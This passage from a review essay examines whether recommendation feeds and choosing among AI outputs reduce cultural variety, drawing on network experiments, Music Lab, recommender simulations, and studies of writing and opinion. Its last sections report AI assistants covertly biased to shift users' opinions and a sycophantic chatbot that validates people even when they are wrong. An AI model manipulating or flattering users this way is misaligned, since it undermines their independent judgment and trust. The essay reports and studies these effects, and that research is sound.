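Other experiments included people and let them both choose and rewrite. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, arranged participants in a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, participants selected a story from a neighboring position and elaborated on it, and their version became available to the next participants. One network had only people, one had only GPT-4o agents, and one mixed the two. All three began with the same story, about a man named John who searches for his key while his cat plays with it behind the door.

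The AI network's stories were rated the most creative, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.48 for the human network and 2.33 for the mixed one. They were also the most diverse at the start, but their diversity fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 as the agents returned to cosmic and dreamlike themes. Diversity in the mixed network rose by 0.098 and was the highest of the three by the final rounds. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while the AI agents dropped them and introduced new material. Shiiku and colleagues attribute the mixed network's diversity to this combination of continuity and novelty.

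This is evidence that machines can make a culture more diverse, but it has two weaknesses. The diversity measure compared the words in the stories, so people who kept writing about John's keys scored as less diverse even if their plots differed. The comparison also appears to rest on only one network of each kind, because each condition had 625 contributions, exactly enough to fill one grid for 25 rounds.

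*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* describes a larger experiment by the same team, with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. According to the review by Youngblood and colleagues, mixed networks again overtook AI-only ones in diversity. Combining different AI models in one network brought part of this benefit.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a word-guessing task to study how groups search for ideas. The review reports that mixed groups also did better in this task than groups of only people or only AI models. The mixed groups kept more variety than the AI groups, which settled on a single strategy in 99 percent of rounds.

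People in these networks rewrote stories as well as selecting them, so the benefit may not come from their choices. In another experiment in the review, which used chains of AI-assisted programming, replacing the human who selected among results with an AI model did not make the results worse, as long as a human still wrote the instructions. Someone who only selects may therefore contribute much less variety than the participants in the story networks did.

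### A machine's discovery that people kept

Machines can also find something useful that people would miss, and people can then pass it on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 participants and a puzzle. Players made 10 moves through a network of links, each of which added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points. Most people avoid early losses, so they rarely find this strategy.

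The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were programs that had practiced on 1,000 networks. All later players were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and practiced by copying that player's moves and then solving the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

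Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that had started with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and people in nine of those populations were still using it in the last generation. Between 30 and 50 percent of players in each generation could explain the strategy in writing, so their skill no longer depended on the machine.

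This result depended on people choosing whom to learn from. About 90 percent of the first learners picked a machine, because the machines had the highest scores. In a computer simulation of the same process, machines gave no lasting advantage when learners picked their teachers at random. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works.

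The last condition is the hardest to meet in art. Sinclair and colleagues point out that a song, unlike a tool, can be tested only by how people respond to it. A programmer can run tests on a machine's unusual solution and see that it works, but someone looking at an unusual picture has no such test, and people are poor at picking out the most creative idea in a set. Useful machine discoveries should therefore spread more reliably in engineering than in fiction.

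The experiment also shows that a culture can gain abilities while losing independent traditions. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned through a chain that began with a machine, so none of the chains that people started in the first generation had survived.

The history of Go is another reason to be cautious about predicting long-term effects. Youngblood and colleagues report in their review that, in a record of games spanning four centuries, superhuman AI only modestly and briefly disrupted how professionals open. AI did not start the decline in the variety of openings, which peaked in the early 1980s and then fell as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones.

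### When separate groups protect variety

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how different ways of using AI spread. It distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. Someone who picks a finished story from four candidates is close to using AI as a substitute.

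The model extends one that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person. The average learner falls short, but learners vary, and occasionally one surpasses the teacher. A person's new skill comes from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. Its peak is α below the teacher's skill, and β sets how widely the results spread. In a group of N learners, the expected skill of the best one, compared with the teacher's, is

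−α + β · (ln N + 0.58).

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α and β, and that substitute use reduces them more than complement use does. In their main comparison, complement use reduces α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while substitute use halves both. The table applies these reductions to 1,000 people with invented starting values of 5 for α and 1 for β.

| Everyone's use of AI | α | β | Average learner compared with the teacher | Best learner compared with the teacher |
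|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitute use is best for the average learner in any one generation. But the best learner becomes the next generation's teacher, and the teacher's skill rises less than half as fast with substitute use as with complement use. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, AI use started with 10 percent of the population and spread. Populations with complement users overtook those with substitute users after 18 generations.

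In the model, substitute use eventually displaces everything else in a population that mixes freely, so the population doesn't reach that better outcome by itself. People tend to adopt the habits of those more skilled than themselves, and at any given moment substitute users are more skilled on average. Substitute users also benefit from the role models that complement users help to produce.

Boundaries between groups can prevent this. If people mostly copy others in their own group, a group of complement users has time to gain an advantage, and outsiders then adopt its habits. In one example, complement use won when 85 percent of each person's interactions were reserved for their own group. But the parameters printed for that run give both kinds of use the same gain in accuracy, which removes most of the reason to prefer substitute use. In a wider set of simulations that gave substitute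 use a larger gain in accuracy, complement use spread only when the reserved share was above about 90 percent, a level few online communities reach.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested Henrich's model directly and that they assumed the effects of AI in their version. In the model, AI never discovers anything and only helps people learn from other people, whereas in the puzzle experiment the machines were the best teachers. If AI keeps supplying better strategies, and people can recognize and learn them, substitute use might not slow progress the way the model predicts. The warning is more convincing for work where people have to supply the new ideas.

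The formula for random copying also shows how boundaries between groups affect variety. With a μ of 0.001, 1,000 people who copy one another freely keep about 3 effective versions. If they split into ten groups of 100 that never copy from each other, the total rises to about 12, but each person sees less variety than before, because two people in the same group have the same version 83 percent of the time. Some contact between groups is also useful. The review by Youngblood and colleagues describes experiments in which partly connected groups reached complex innovations that fully connected groups never produced.

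A shared generator can undo this protection because it reaches every group at once. If one person in 1,000 takes the generator's most common idea each round, that idea eventually accounts for half of all versions on average, and the effective number of versions across the ten groups falls from 12 back to about 3. Zhong and colleagues recommend training many specialized models on different data. Giving each group a different company's chatbot would not be enough, because separately trained models already give similar answers to the same request.

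## What recommendation feeds show about choice and sameness

For about two decades, people have picked songs, films and products from lists that a program ranked using earlier picks. These recommendation feeds provide the longest-running evidence on what happens when people choose from options a machine offers. They also shape much of what people consume. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates from 2008 that recommendations drove 35 percent of product choices on Amazon and 60 percent of viewing choices on Netflix.

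A feed's program estimates how much a user will like each item and shows the items with the highest estimates first. The user picks one, usually from near the top. The program records the pick, and its developers retrain it on all the picks so far. The next list therefore reflects what earlier lists showed as well as what users like. In a record of plays alone, a song that nobody saw looks the same as a song that everybody saw and disliked.

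### One person's range and the population's range

The variety one person consumes and the variety across a population can move in opposite directions. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed how this can happen when recommendations lead each person to new products, but often to the same ones as everyone else. The first two rows of the table are an example from Holtz and colleagues, with four people and four works, A to D. The last row adds another possibility. The chance of a match is the probability that two plays, one from each of two people picked at random, are of the same work.

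| What the four people play | Works per person | Chance that two people's plays match | Share of plays for the most popular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B / C / D | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| AB / AB / AB / AB | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| AB / BC / CD / DA | 2 | 17% | 25% |

When everyone plays A and B, each person plays a wider range than before and can truthfully say the recommendations helped them discover something. But people have become more alike, and C and D have lost their audience.

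In the last row, people also overlap more than at first, but only because each of them plays more works, not because any work has become more popular than the others. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found this effect among people who started using Spotify. They listened to a larger set of music, which makes overlap more likely even if nobody steers them toward the same songs. After the study adjusted for this, their listening had become less similar. A rise in overlap is therefore weak evidence that a feed makes people's choices more alike.

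Many studies avoid this problem by measuring how concentrated consumption is. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every work gets an equal share and close to 1 when a few works get almost everything.

### Music Lab

The best-known experiment on popularity and choice is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the people who saw these counts among eight "worlds", each of which kept its own counts, starting from zero.

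They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which amounts to a very simple recommendation feed.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing download counts. Success also became harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs by downloads. The researchers judged a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

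A simple model shows how luck can produce both effects. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In the long run, every split between the two songs is equally likely. Half the time, therefore, one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the downloads, and nobody can predict which one.

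This matters for control as well as for variety. Every participant in Music Lab chose freely, but the winners depended partly on who happened to arrive first. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, reversed the songs' popularity before showing it to some of its 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

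### Simulations of the feedback loop

Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same counts, but modern feeds give each user a different list. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated what happens when developers keep retraining such a feed on picks it has already influenced. In each round, each of the 100 simulated users consumed one item they had not consumed before, and ten new items entered the catalog.

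The simulated users could judge almost exactly how much they would enjoy an item, but they also favored items near the top of the list. Each user picked the item with the highest value of

expected enjoyment × (position in the list)^−0.8.

A user would therefore choose the tenth item over the top one only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much. This is a strong assumption, but the researchers based it on how often people click on lower results, and they report that other formulas gave similar findings.

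The study compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by their features, one by what a user's friends had consumed, and one by patterns in all users' behavior (matrix factorization). The other two were a random ranking and an ideal one based on users' true tastes. The ideal ranking is the important baseline because people with similar tastes should consume some of the same things even when a feed matches their tastes perfectly.

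When the simulation trained each recommender only once, after 50 rounds, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking, but the difference soon faded. When it retrained them every round for 90 rounds, every recommender except the random ranking made users more alike than the ideal ranking did. This excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users with more excess similarity generally got less enjoyment, so repeated retraining served people with unusual tastes worst.

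The simulated users' behavior became more alike even though their preferences never changed, so similar consumption does not show that people have come to want the same things.

The excess similarity is not inevitable either. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted users' picks in training to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations. This increased enjoyment and made users less alike.

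Later simulations also show that recommendations can affect individual and collective variety differently, but the results vary with the recommender and the data. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), individuals bought a wider range as simulated shoppers relied more on recommendations, and the Gini coefficient of each shopper's own purchases fell by 11 to 35 percent. With most recommenders, purchases across all shoppers became more concentrated. With the most accurate recommender, however, collective variety fell at first but returned to about its original level when shoppers always followed recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that individual variety rose sharply with every recommender on data from the music site Last.fm, but changed only mildly on data from Amazon.

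### Experiments on real shoppers and listeners

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a retail experiment that found the same pattern among real customers. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers and covered 1,138,238 visitors. Most saw no recommendations. The site randomly assigned about a tenth of visitors to see what other viewers of the same item had also viewed, and another tenth to see what buyers of that item had also bought.

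Both kinds of recommendation made sales across the store more concentrated, and those based on purchases had the larger effect. The store's best-selling narrow product category took 5.6 percent of sales with purchase-based recommendations, compared with 2.2 percent without recommendations. Individual shoppers' purchases did not become more concentrated. Among people shopping for movies, each person's range widened significantly, while overall sales concentrated on fewer genres. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that recommendations helped people explore, but that similar people explored the same products.

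Niche products also sold more, but they lost market share because popular products gained even more. This is narrowing in a limited sense, since the makers of niche products had more customers than they would have had without recommendations. The evidence on individual buyers is weaker than the evidence on the whole store, because most bought only one item.

The Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues found the opposite on both measures. It covered 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. A program chose the podcasts for some subscribers based on their music listening and basic personal details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their own age group, gender and country.

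Personalized suggestions increased podcast plays by 28.9 percent compared with a list of popular podcasts. Among people who played at least one podcast, they reduced the variety of categories each person played by 11.5 percent but increased the differences between listeners by 6 percent.

The figure for individual variety needs some caution because the two groups of listeners were not strictly comparable. Personalization attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing. But an estimate for people who would have listened either way also showed a narrower range. Some of the fall in variety may come from podcasts with fewer category labels. In plays that began elsewhere in the app, individual variety was only 3.3 percent lower. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended.

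Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict with the retail study to different algorithms, settings and ways of measuring diversity. But they also found that personalization lowered the Gini coefficient for podcasts from 0.69 to 0.64, which means plays became less concentrated. The retail study used the same kind of measure, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison groups probably matter more. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, and its recommenders could not suggest products that had little sales history. Spotify compared personal suggestions with a list of hits shared by everyone in the same demographic group, and almost any personal list would spread people out more than a shared one.

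### What the newest evidence adds

Recent studies of Netflix fit this explanation. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) used an experiment with 8.5 million users to measure the effects of improving a recommender. Better recommendations increased total viewing and made users rely on them more. They also shifted viewing from the most popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, but hardly affected the most niche titles.

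*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate what would happen if Netflix went back to simpler recommendation methods. Matrix factorization would reduce engagement by 4 percent and a popularity ranking by 12 percent, and both would make viewing less diverse. Titles of middling popularity gained the most from personalization.

All the researchers on the 2026 study worked at Netflix, and nearly all of those on the 2025 study had a financial stake in the company. Their results are still the best recent evidence against the idea that better recommenders push everyone toward the same hits, but they don't settle whether people would watch a wider range without recommendations.

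Listening records suggest that people choose more varied music when they look for it themselves. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analyzed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. It measured how tightly each listener's songs clustered in an embedding that places songs close together if they often appear in the same playlists. Music that people searched for or collected was typically much more diverse than music from radio stations and personalized or curated playlists. Listeners who diversified over time did so by moving away from these stations and playlists.

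This comparison doesn't prove that algorithms narrow listening, because a station built from one song is supposed to play similar songs, and people may turn to it when they want that. Access to a large catalog can also widen listening. *Changing their tune* (2018) reports that six months after people adopted streaming, they were still playing substantially more music, and a more diverse mix of it.

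Companies also have a reason to care about variety. Anderson and colleagues found that listeners with diverse tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than those with narrow tastes who played as many songs. But listeners with diverse tastes may just like music more, in which case pushing others toward variety would not keep them on Spotify.

Popular accounts often make a much stronger claim. *Temperature Zero for Culture* (Leek, 2026) describes a model in which forty almost equally common options collapse to one dominant option within a few dozen rounds of recommendation. Leek argues that a program that is unsure about a user predicts the average, so personalization pulls people toward the crowd. That is plausible when the program has little information, but as it learns more about a user, its best guess moves from the crowd's average toward that user's own tastes.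 Consistent with this, better recommendations in the Netflix experiment reduced the share of the biggest hits.

Leek also reports that, on average, two London shopping streets share almost half their mix of restaurant cuisines. A single snapshot can't show whether the streets used to differ more or whether algorithms contributed to the overlap.

### When people select a drawing and then change it

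Studies of feeds measure what people consume, but people who choose among AI outputs are also making something. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, by Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,008 people both selected and created drawings, each a small grid of 256 black or white squares. Each participant saw up to 12 recent drawings, selected one, changed between 1 and 24 of its squares, and added the result for the next person to see.

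The researchers ran 128 separate markets for 60 rounds each. In half of them, participants could see how often earlier participants had selected each image. The researchers paired each of these markets with one that started from the same image but showed no counts.

| Average result | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that differ between two images in a market | 16.5% | 19.1% |
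| Difference in content, by embedding distance | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Inequality in how often images were selected (Gini) | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Selections that followed popularity | 26% | 5% |
| Selections that appeared random | 26% | 43% |
| Selections based on the image itself | 45% | 49% |
| Changes that turned an image into something else | 22% | 25% |

Showing popularity counts made images more alike and success more unequal. Estimates from a statistical model of how people selected images suggest why. People who saw the counts relied on their own judgment of the images almost as often as people who didn't. Popularity mostly replaced random selection, which had given less popular images a chance.

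Participants who saw the counts also altered slightly fewer squares and more often extended an existing pattern. In terms of the Price equation, the loss of variety came with changes in both selection and rewriting, whereas in Music Lab the songs never changed. Gautheron and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller edits may partly reflect which images people had selected.

For the first 48 rounds, other people rated images from markets with visible counts as less attractive and less creative than images from markets without visible counts. In the last 12 rounds, the gap shrank and may have reversed, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that large changes help while images are poor and do more harm once the images are good, so cautious editing may eventually protect quality.

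The researchers asked participants to try to get others to select their drawings. The findings therefore apply best to people who compete for attention, such as artists who post AI pictures in a public gallery. Someone making a birthday card at home has less reason to follow what is popular.

### How far the comparison with generators holds

Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes both recommenders and language models as systems that automatically filter and recombine culture. Recommenders mainly filter works that many people made, whereas language models generate the options themselves and leave some of the filtering to the person choosing.

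The problem that Chaney and colleagues simulated applies most directly to generators. Developers who train a generator on people's picks are also learning from choices among options that an earlier version supplied. They can't learn from the picks alone what people would have chosen from a wider set, as with the grieving user who saw only secular replies. The problem is harder to fix in a generator than in a feed, because a feed's developers can test an overlooked song by showing it to a few users, while a generator's developers first have to get the model to produce the missing kind of output.

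The difference between individual and collective variety also applies to chatbots, which can give each user ideas that are new to them but that thousands of others have also received. The people who independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle" may each have felt that the AI had broadened their thinking. So asking users whether a generator helps them explore can't show whether it reduces variety across a culture.

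The Spotify experiment suggests that personalization could make users of AI generators less alike. Without it, everyone who sends the same request gets outputs from the same distribution, much as if they were all shown the same list of popular podcasts. Profiles such as Midjourney's might increase the differences between users while narrowing what each one sees. This is only a prediction, because podcast recommendations select from existing shows, while a profile changes how new pictures look.

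The Music Lab results apply less well here because they depend on people seeing what others chose. A person who picks from four replies in a private chat sees no download counts. Early picks could still influence later users if people publicly share the replies they pick or developers train models on those picks. But models can also produce sameness without any social influence, as when separate models kept comparing time to a river.

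Unpopular work is also safer in a feed than in a generator. A song that the feed never recommends stays in the catalog, where listeners can search for it, and its maker can keep writing others. A style that a generator has almost stopped producing rarely appears among the outputs people choose from. Feeds can reduce the supply of unusual work too. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix use data on customer behavior to decide what to produce. But that happens through many producers' decisions, while retraining one popular generator can change what all its users see at once.

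Sameness in a feed may also do less harm than sameness in AI-written work. If a million people listen to one song, the other songs still exist, but if a million people publish nearly identical AI stories instead of writing their own, there are fewer different stories for anyone to find.

A large advantage of generators is that users can ask for something that doesn't exist yet, while searching a feed finds only what somebody has already made. Spotify listeners found more varied music on their own, which suggests that people who write their own requests may get more varied results than people who take what appears first. That depends on how well the generator responds, since generators often produced the usual metaphors even when asked for startling ones.

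## How choosing changes what people want

Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated feed users fixed tastes. Real tastes change, and generators may be one of the causes. The usual defense of choosing is that people's picks pull the generator toward what they want, which assumes that their values come from somewhere other than the AI. If the generator has shaped what they want, their picks may only feed its own tendencies back into it. In the town where everyone picks a white house from the catalog, the residents have less control than they appear to if they like white because the catalog has shown mostly white houses for years.

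### When taste follows the generator

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues model this possibility as a curation loop in which users tend to pick candidates that fit their current preference. Developers train each new generator on the picks, either alone or mixed with reference data, which comes from outside the loop and may include human-made pictures. Users' preference then moves toward the average of what the new generator produces:

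new preference = (1 − β) · old preference + β · average output,

where β sets how quickly users adapt.

Suppose a generator makes 55 percent watercolors and 45 percent oil paintings. Its users see two pictures at a time and at first like both styles equally. Each round, their preference moves a tenth of the way toward the generator's average, and developers train the generator only on the pictures users pick. Suppose also that users with the strongest possible taste for watercolors would pick a watercolor over an oil painting 99 percent of the time.

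| Round | Watercolors among the outputs | Chance that users pick a watercolor over an oil painting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 12 | 98% | 88% |

Nobody preferred watercolors at the start. The generator produced slightly more watercolors than oil paintings, which gave users a slight taste for watercolors, and their picks then led it to produce even more of them. If the generator had started with 55 percent oil paintings, oil paintings would have come to dominate instead.

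Wei and colleagues prove that when developers train a generator only on the outputs users pick, the generator and users' tastes can settle on any single option and stay there. For example, once a generator makes only watercolors, users can't pick anything else, so retraining changes nothing and their taste settles on watercolors. An option will take over if it has a large enough early lead in both the generator's output and users' preferences, and this happens faster when users choose from more candidates.

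Reference data can prevent this because it pulls the generator back toward a fixed mix in every round. If the pull is strong enough, two systems that start far apart get closer each round until they reach the same end state. In the watercolor example, suppose the reference data is half watercolors and half oil paintings. If reference data makes up more than about 56 percent of the training data, the generator returns to an even balance whatever mix it starts with. At 50 percent, the style that leads early settles at about 64 percent of outputs.

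A single end state protects variety, but it does not give users more control. If the system ends in the same place wherever it starts, users' original preferences don't affect the result, while whoever selects the reference data has a large influence on it. In every end state of the model, users' preference also matches the generator's average output, so an observer can't tell from their satisfaction whether the generator adapted to them or they adapted to it.

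### What the tests of this model show

Wei and colleagues tested the model with image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. A formula simulated the users' picks, so no people took part. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes and training used only their picks, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of outputs to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate when the users initially preferred cats. When reference data made up 90 percent of the training data, all ten categories stayed about equally common in both cases. The researchers also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on news articles about four topics, and report that these results support the theory too.

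The airplane and cat runs are weak evidence that a generator can give people new tastes. The simulated users already had a strong preference, and that preference moved only 1 percent of the way toward the generator's average each round. A generator trained on the picks of people who love airplanes would end up producing mostly airplanes even if their taste never changed. The runs do show that the starting point can determine the result, and the researchers found the same lock-in when they varied how quickly users adapt.

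Developers also can't use the theory to work out how much reference data they need. With the settings used in the picture experiments, the formula guarantees a single end state only if users' picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, but in practice 10 percent was low enough.

The kind of reference data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 percent of outputs. All four fell short when evenly spread reference data made up half of the training data, but exceeded 8 percent when reference data made up only a third and came from a mix the researchers had designed to protect them.

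The model's largest simplification is that all users share one preference. It can't show whether people with unusual tastes would keep them, or whether their picks would keep rare styles available to others. The users also see only the generator's output and never tire of what is common. Real people have friends, museums and old books, so their tastes would probably drift more slowly.

### Taste and style

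There is little direct evidence that choosing among AI outputs changes what people like. Researchers have more often measured how people express themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied both with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each person wrote four short texts in English, three about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for leave. Just over half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

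With AI, the average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program correctly identified the writer's country for 91 percent of texts written without AI and 84 percent of those written with it. For the emails to the boss, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent. AI also moved Indian texts toward Americans' unaided writing more than it moved American texts toward Indians'. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described its religious meaning and rituals of worship, while those who used AI tended to write more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

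*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that this kind of similarity score partly reflects how long texts are. Length probably doesn't explain this result, because all four groups wrote texts of similar length. A more serious weakness is that the main statistical test treats almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts. The rise in similarity is therefore less certain than the reported significance suggests.

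The evidence on taste from this experiment is much weaker. The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians without AI named sushi as their favorite food, while three of the 36 with AI did. The share who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same, at 12.5 percent without AI and 13.9 percent with it. Agarwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for strong conclusions. Participants may also have accepted "sushi" to finish a paid task without coming to like it more.

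*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI doesn't always push people toward Western styles. In this larger experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to an imagined boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone, then one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words. The table shows the average change from the email each person wrote alone.

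| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| American | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Each group's writing changed most with the draft least like its usual style. This is partly automatic, since an unfamiliar draft starts out further from what a person would have written, and on average 87 to 95 percent of the words people sent came from the draft. The analysis also left out people who hadn't opened both drafts, including 36 percent of the Americans, some of whom said they preferred to write in their own words or distrusted AI.

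The experiment therefore shows that many people will send their boss an email in an unfamiliar style, but not that they have come to prefer it. Sakai and colleagues suggest that recipients may gradually adjust their expectations to the emails they get. If so, style could change across a workplace without anyone having wanted it to. The experiment didn't follow any recipients, so it didn't test this.

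### After the AI is gone

AI's effect on people's ideas may last after they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested this with 61 university students, who worked with or without ChatGPT in a seven-day experiment and took part in a follow-up a month later. Once students lost access to ChatGPT, their gain in creativity disappeared, but their ideas remained more alike.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* found a similar effect with a different kind of help. When a language model gave participants strategies for coming up with ideas, their ideas were less varied, both while they had the help and afterwards. However, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), a large online experiment, found that seeing AI ideas did not change how creative people's own ideas were, either on average or over time.

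Mistakes can also persist. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with advice from a supposed AI system that made systematic errors. They kept making the same kind of error after the advice stopped.

None of these experiments shows that people's preferences changed. The students may have remembered ChatGPT's ideas or way of working, and the people who classified images may have learned a false rule. Still, these results show that taking the AI away doesn't always restore people's earlier variety or judgment.

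### Opinions

The evidence is strongest for opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others got suggestions from GPT-3. The researchers had instructed GPT-3 to argue for one side and did not tell participants this.

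People who wrote with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Both shifts were small, about 0.2 standard deviations.

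Laziness doesn't fully explain the results. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any AI text, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote posts closer to the assistant's view. Most people didn't notice the bias. When the assistant opposed their own view, only 30 percent said its suggestions weren't balanced.

Members of the same team, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, confirmed and extended this finding in a 2026 study of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 of them wrote about standardized tests in education. Suggestions in favor of the tests moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing, as another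 group did, had less effect than seeing suggestions while writing.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved toward its side, while those who wrote alone didn't. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

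Both studies used assistants that the researchers had deliberately biased, so they show that such tools can change opinions but not how much ordinary assistants do. People may infer their opinion from what they have just written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily. The studies measured opinions only shortly after writing, so they do not show whether the change fades within days or builds up in someone who uses the same assistant every day.

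Other kinds of AI text can also influence opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results moved toward its position on four public issues. A summary at the top of the page affected attitudes more than one in the middle.

Warnings may work better when people know that someone is trying to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans against economic views they held that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when researchers had told people that its training data favored the opposing party. A suggestion in a half-finished sentence may feel less like someone else's argument, which could explain why warnings about biased writing assistants failed.

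### Moral judgments and values

There is much less evidence about moral values. One of the closest experiments is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. The researchers tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with the user. A label saying the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

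Feeling right in one quarrel is a moral judgment, but it isn't a lasting value such as fairness or loyalty. A sycophantic chatbot also doesn't necessarily make people more alike. If two friends each consult one about their argument, both may become surer of their own side and less open to change, without their views moving any closer together.

AI can also weaken existing attitudes. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* showed people AI recommendations while they chose traits to describe men and women. Recommendations that fit gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The experiment measured choices people made while seeing the recommendations, so it provides little evidence about their attitudes afterwards.

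None of these experiments followed people's moral values over months of choosing among AI outputs. The idea that choosing gradually changes values rests mostly on theory and on an analogy with changes in opinion. The analogy may be poor, because people probably hold their religion or sense of justice more firmly than their view of standardized tests.

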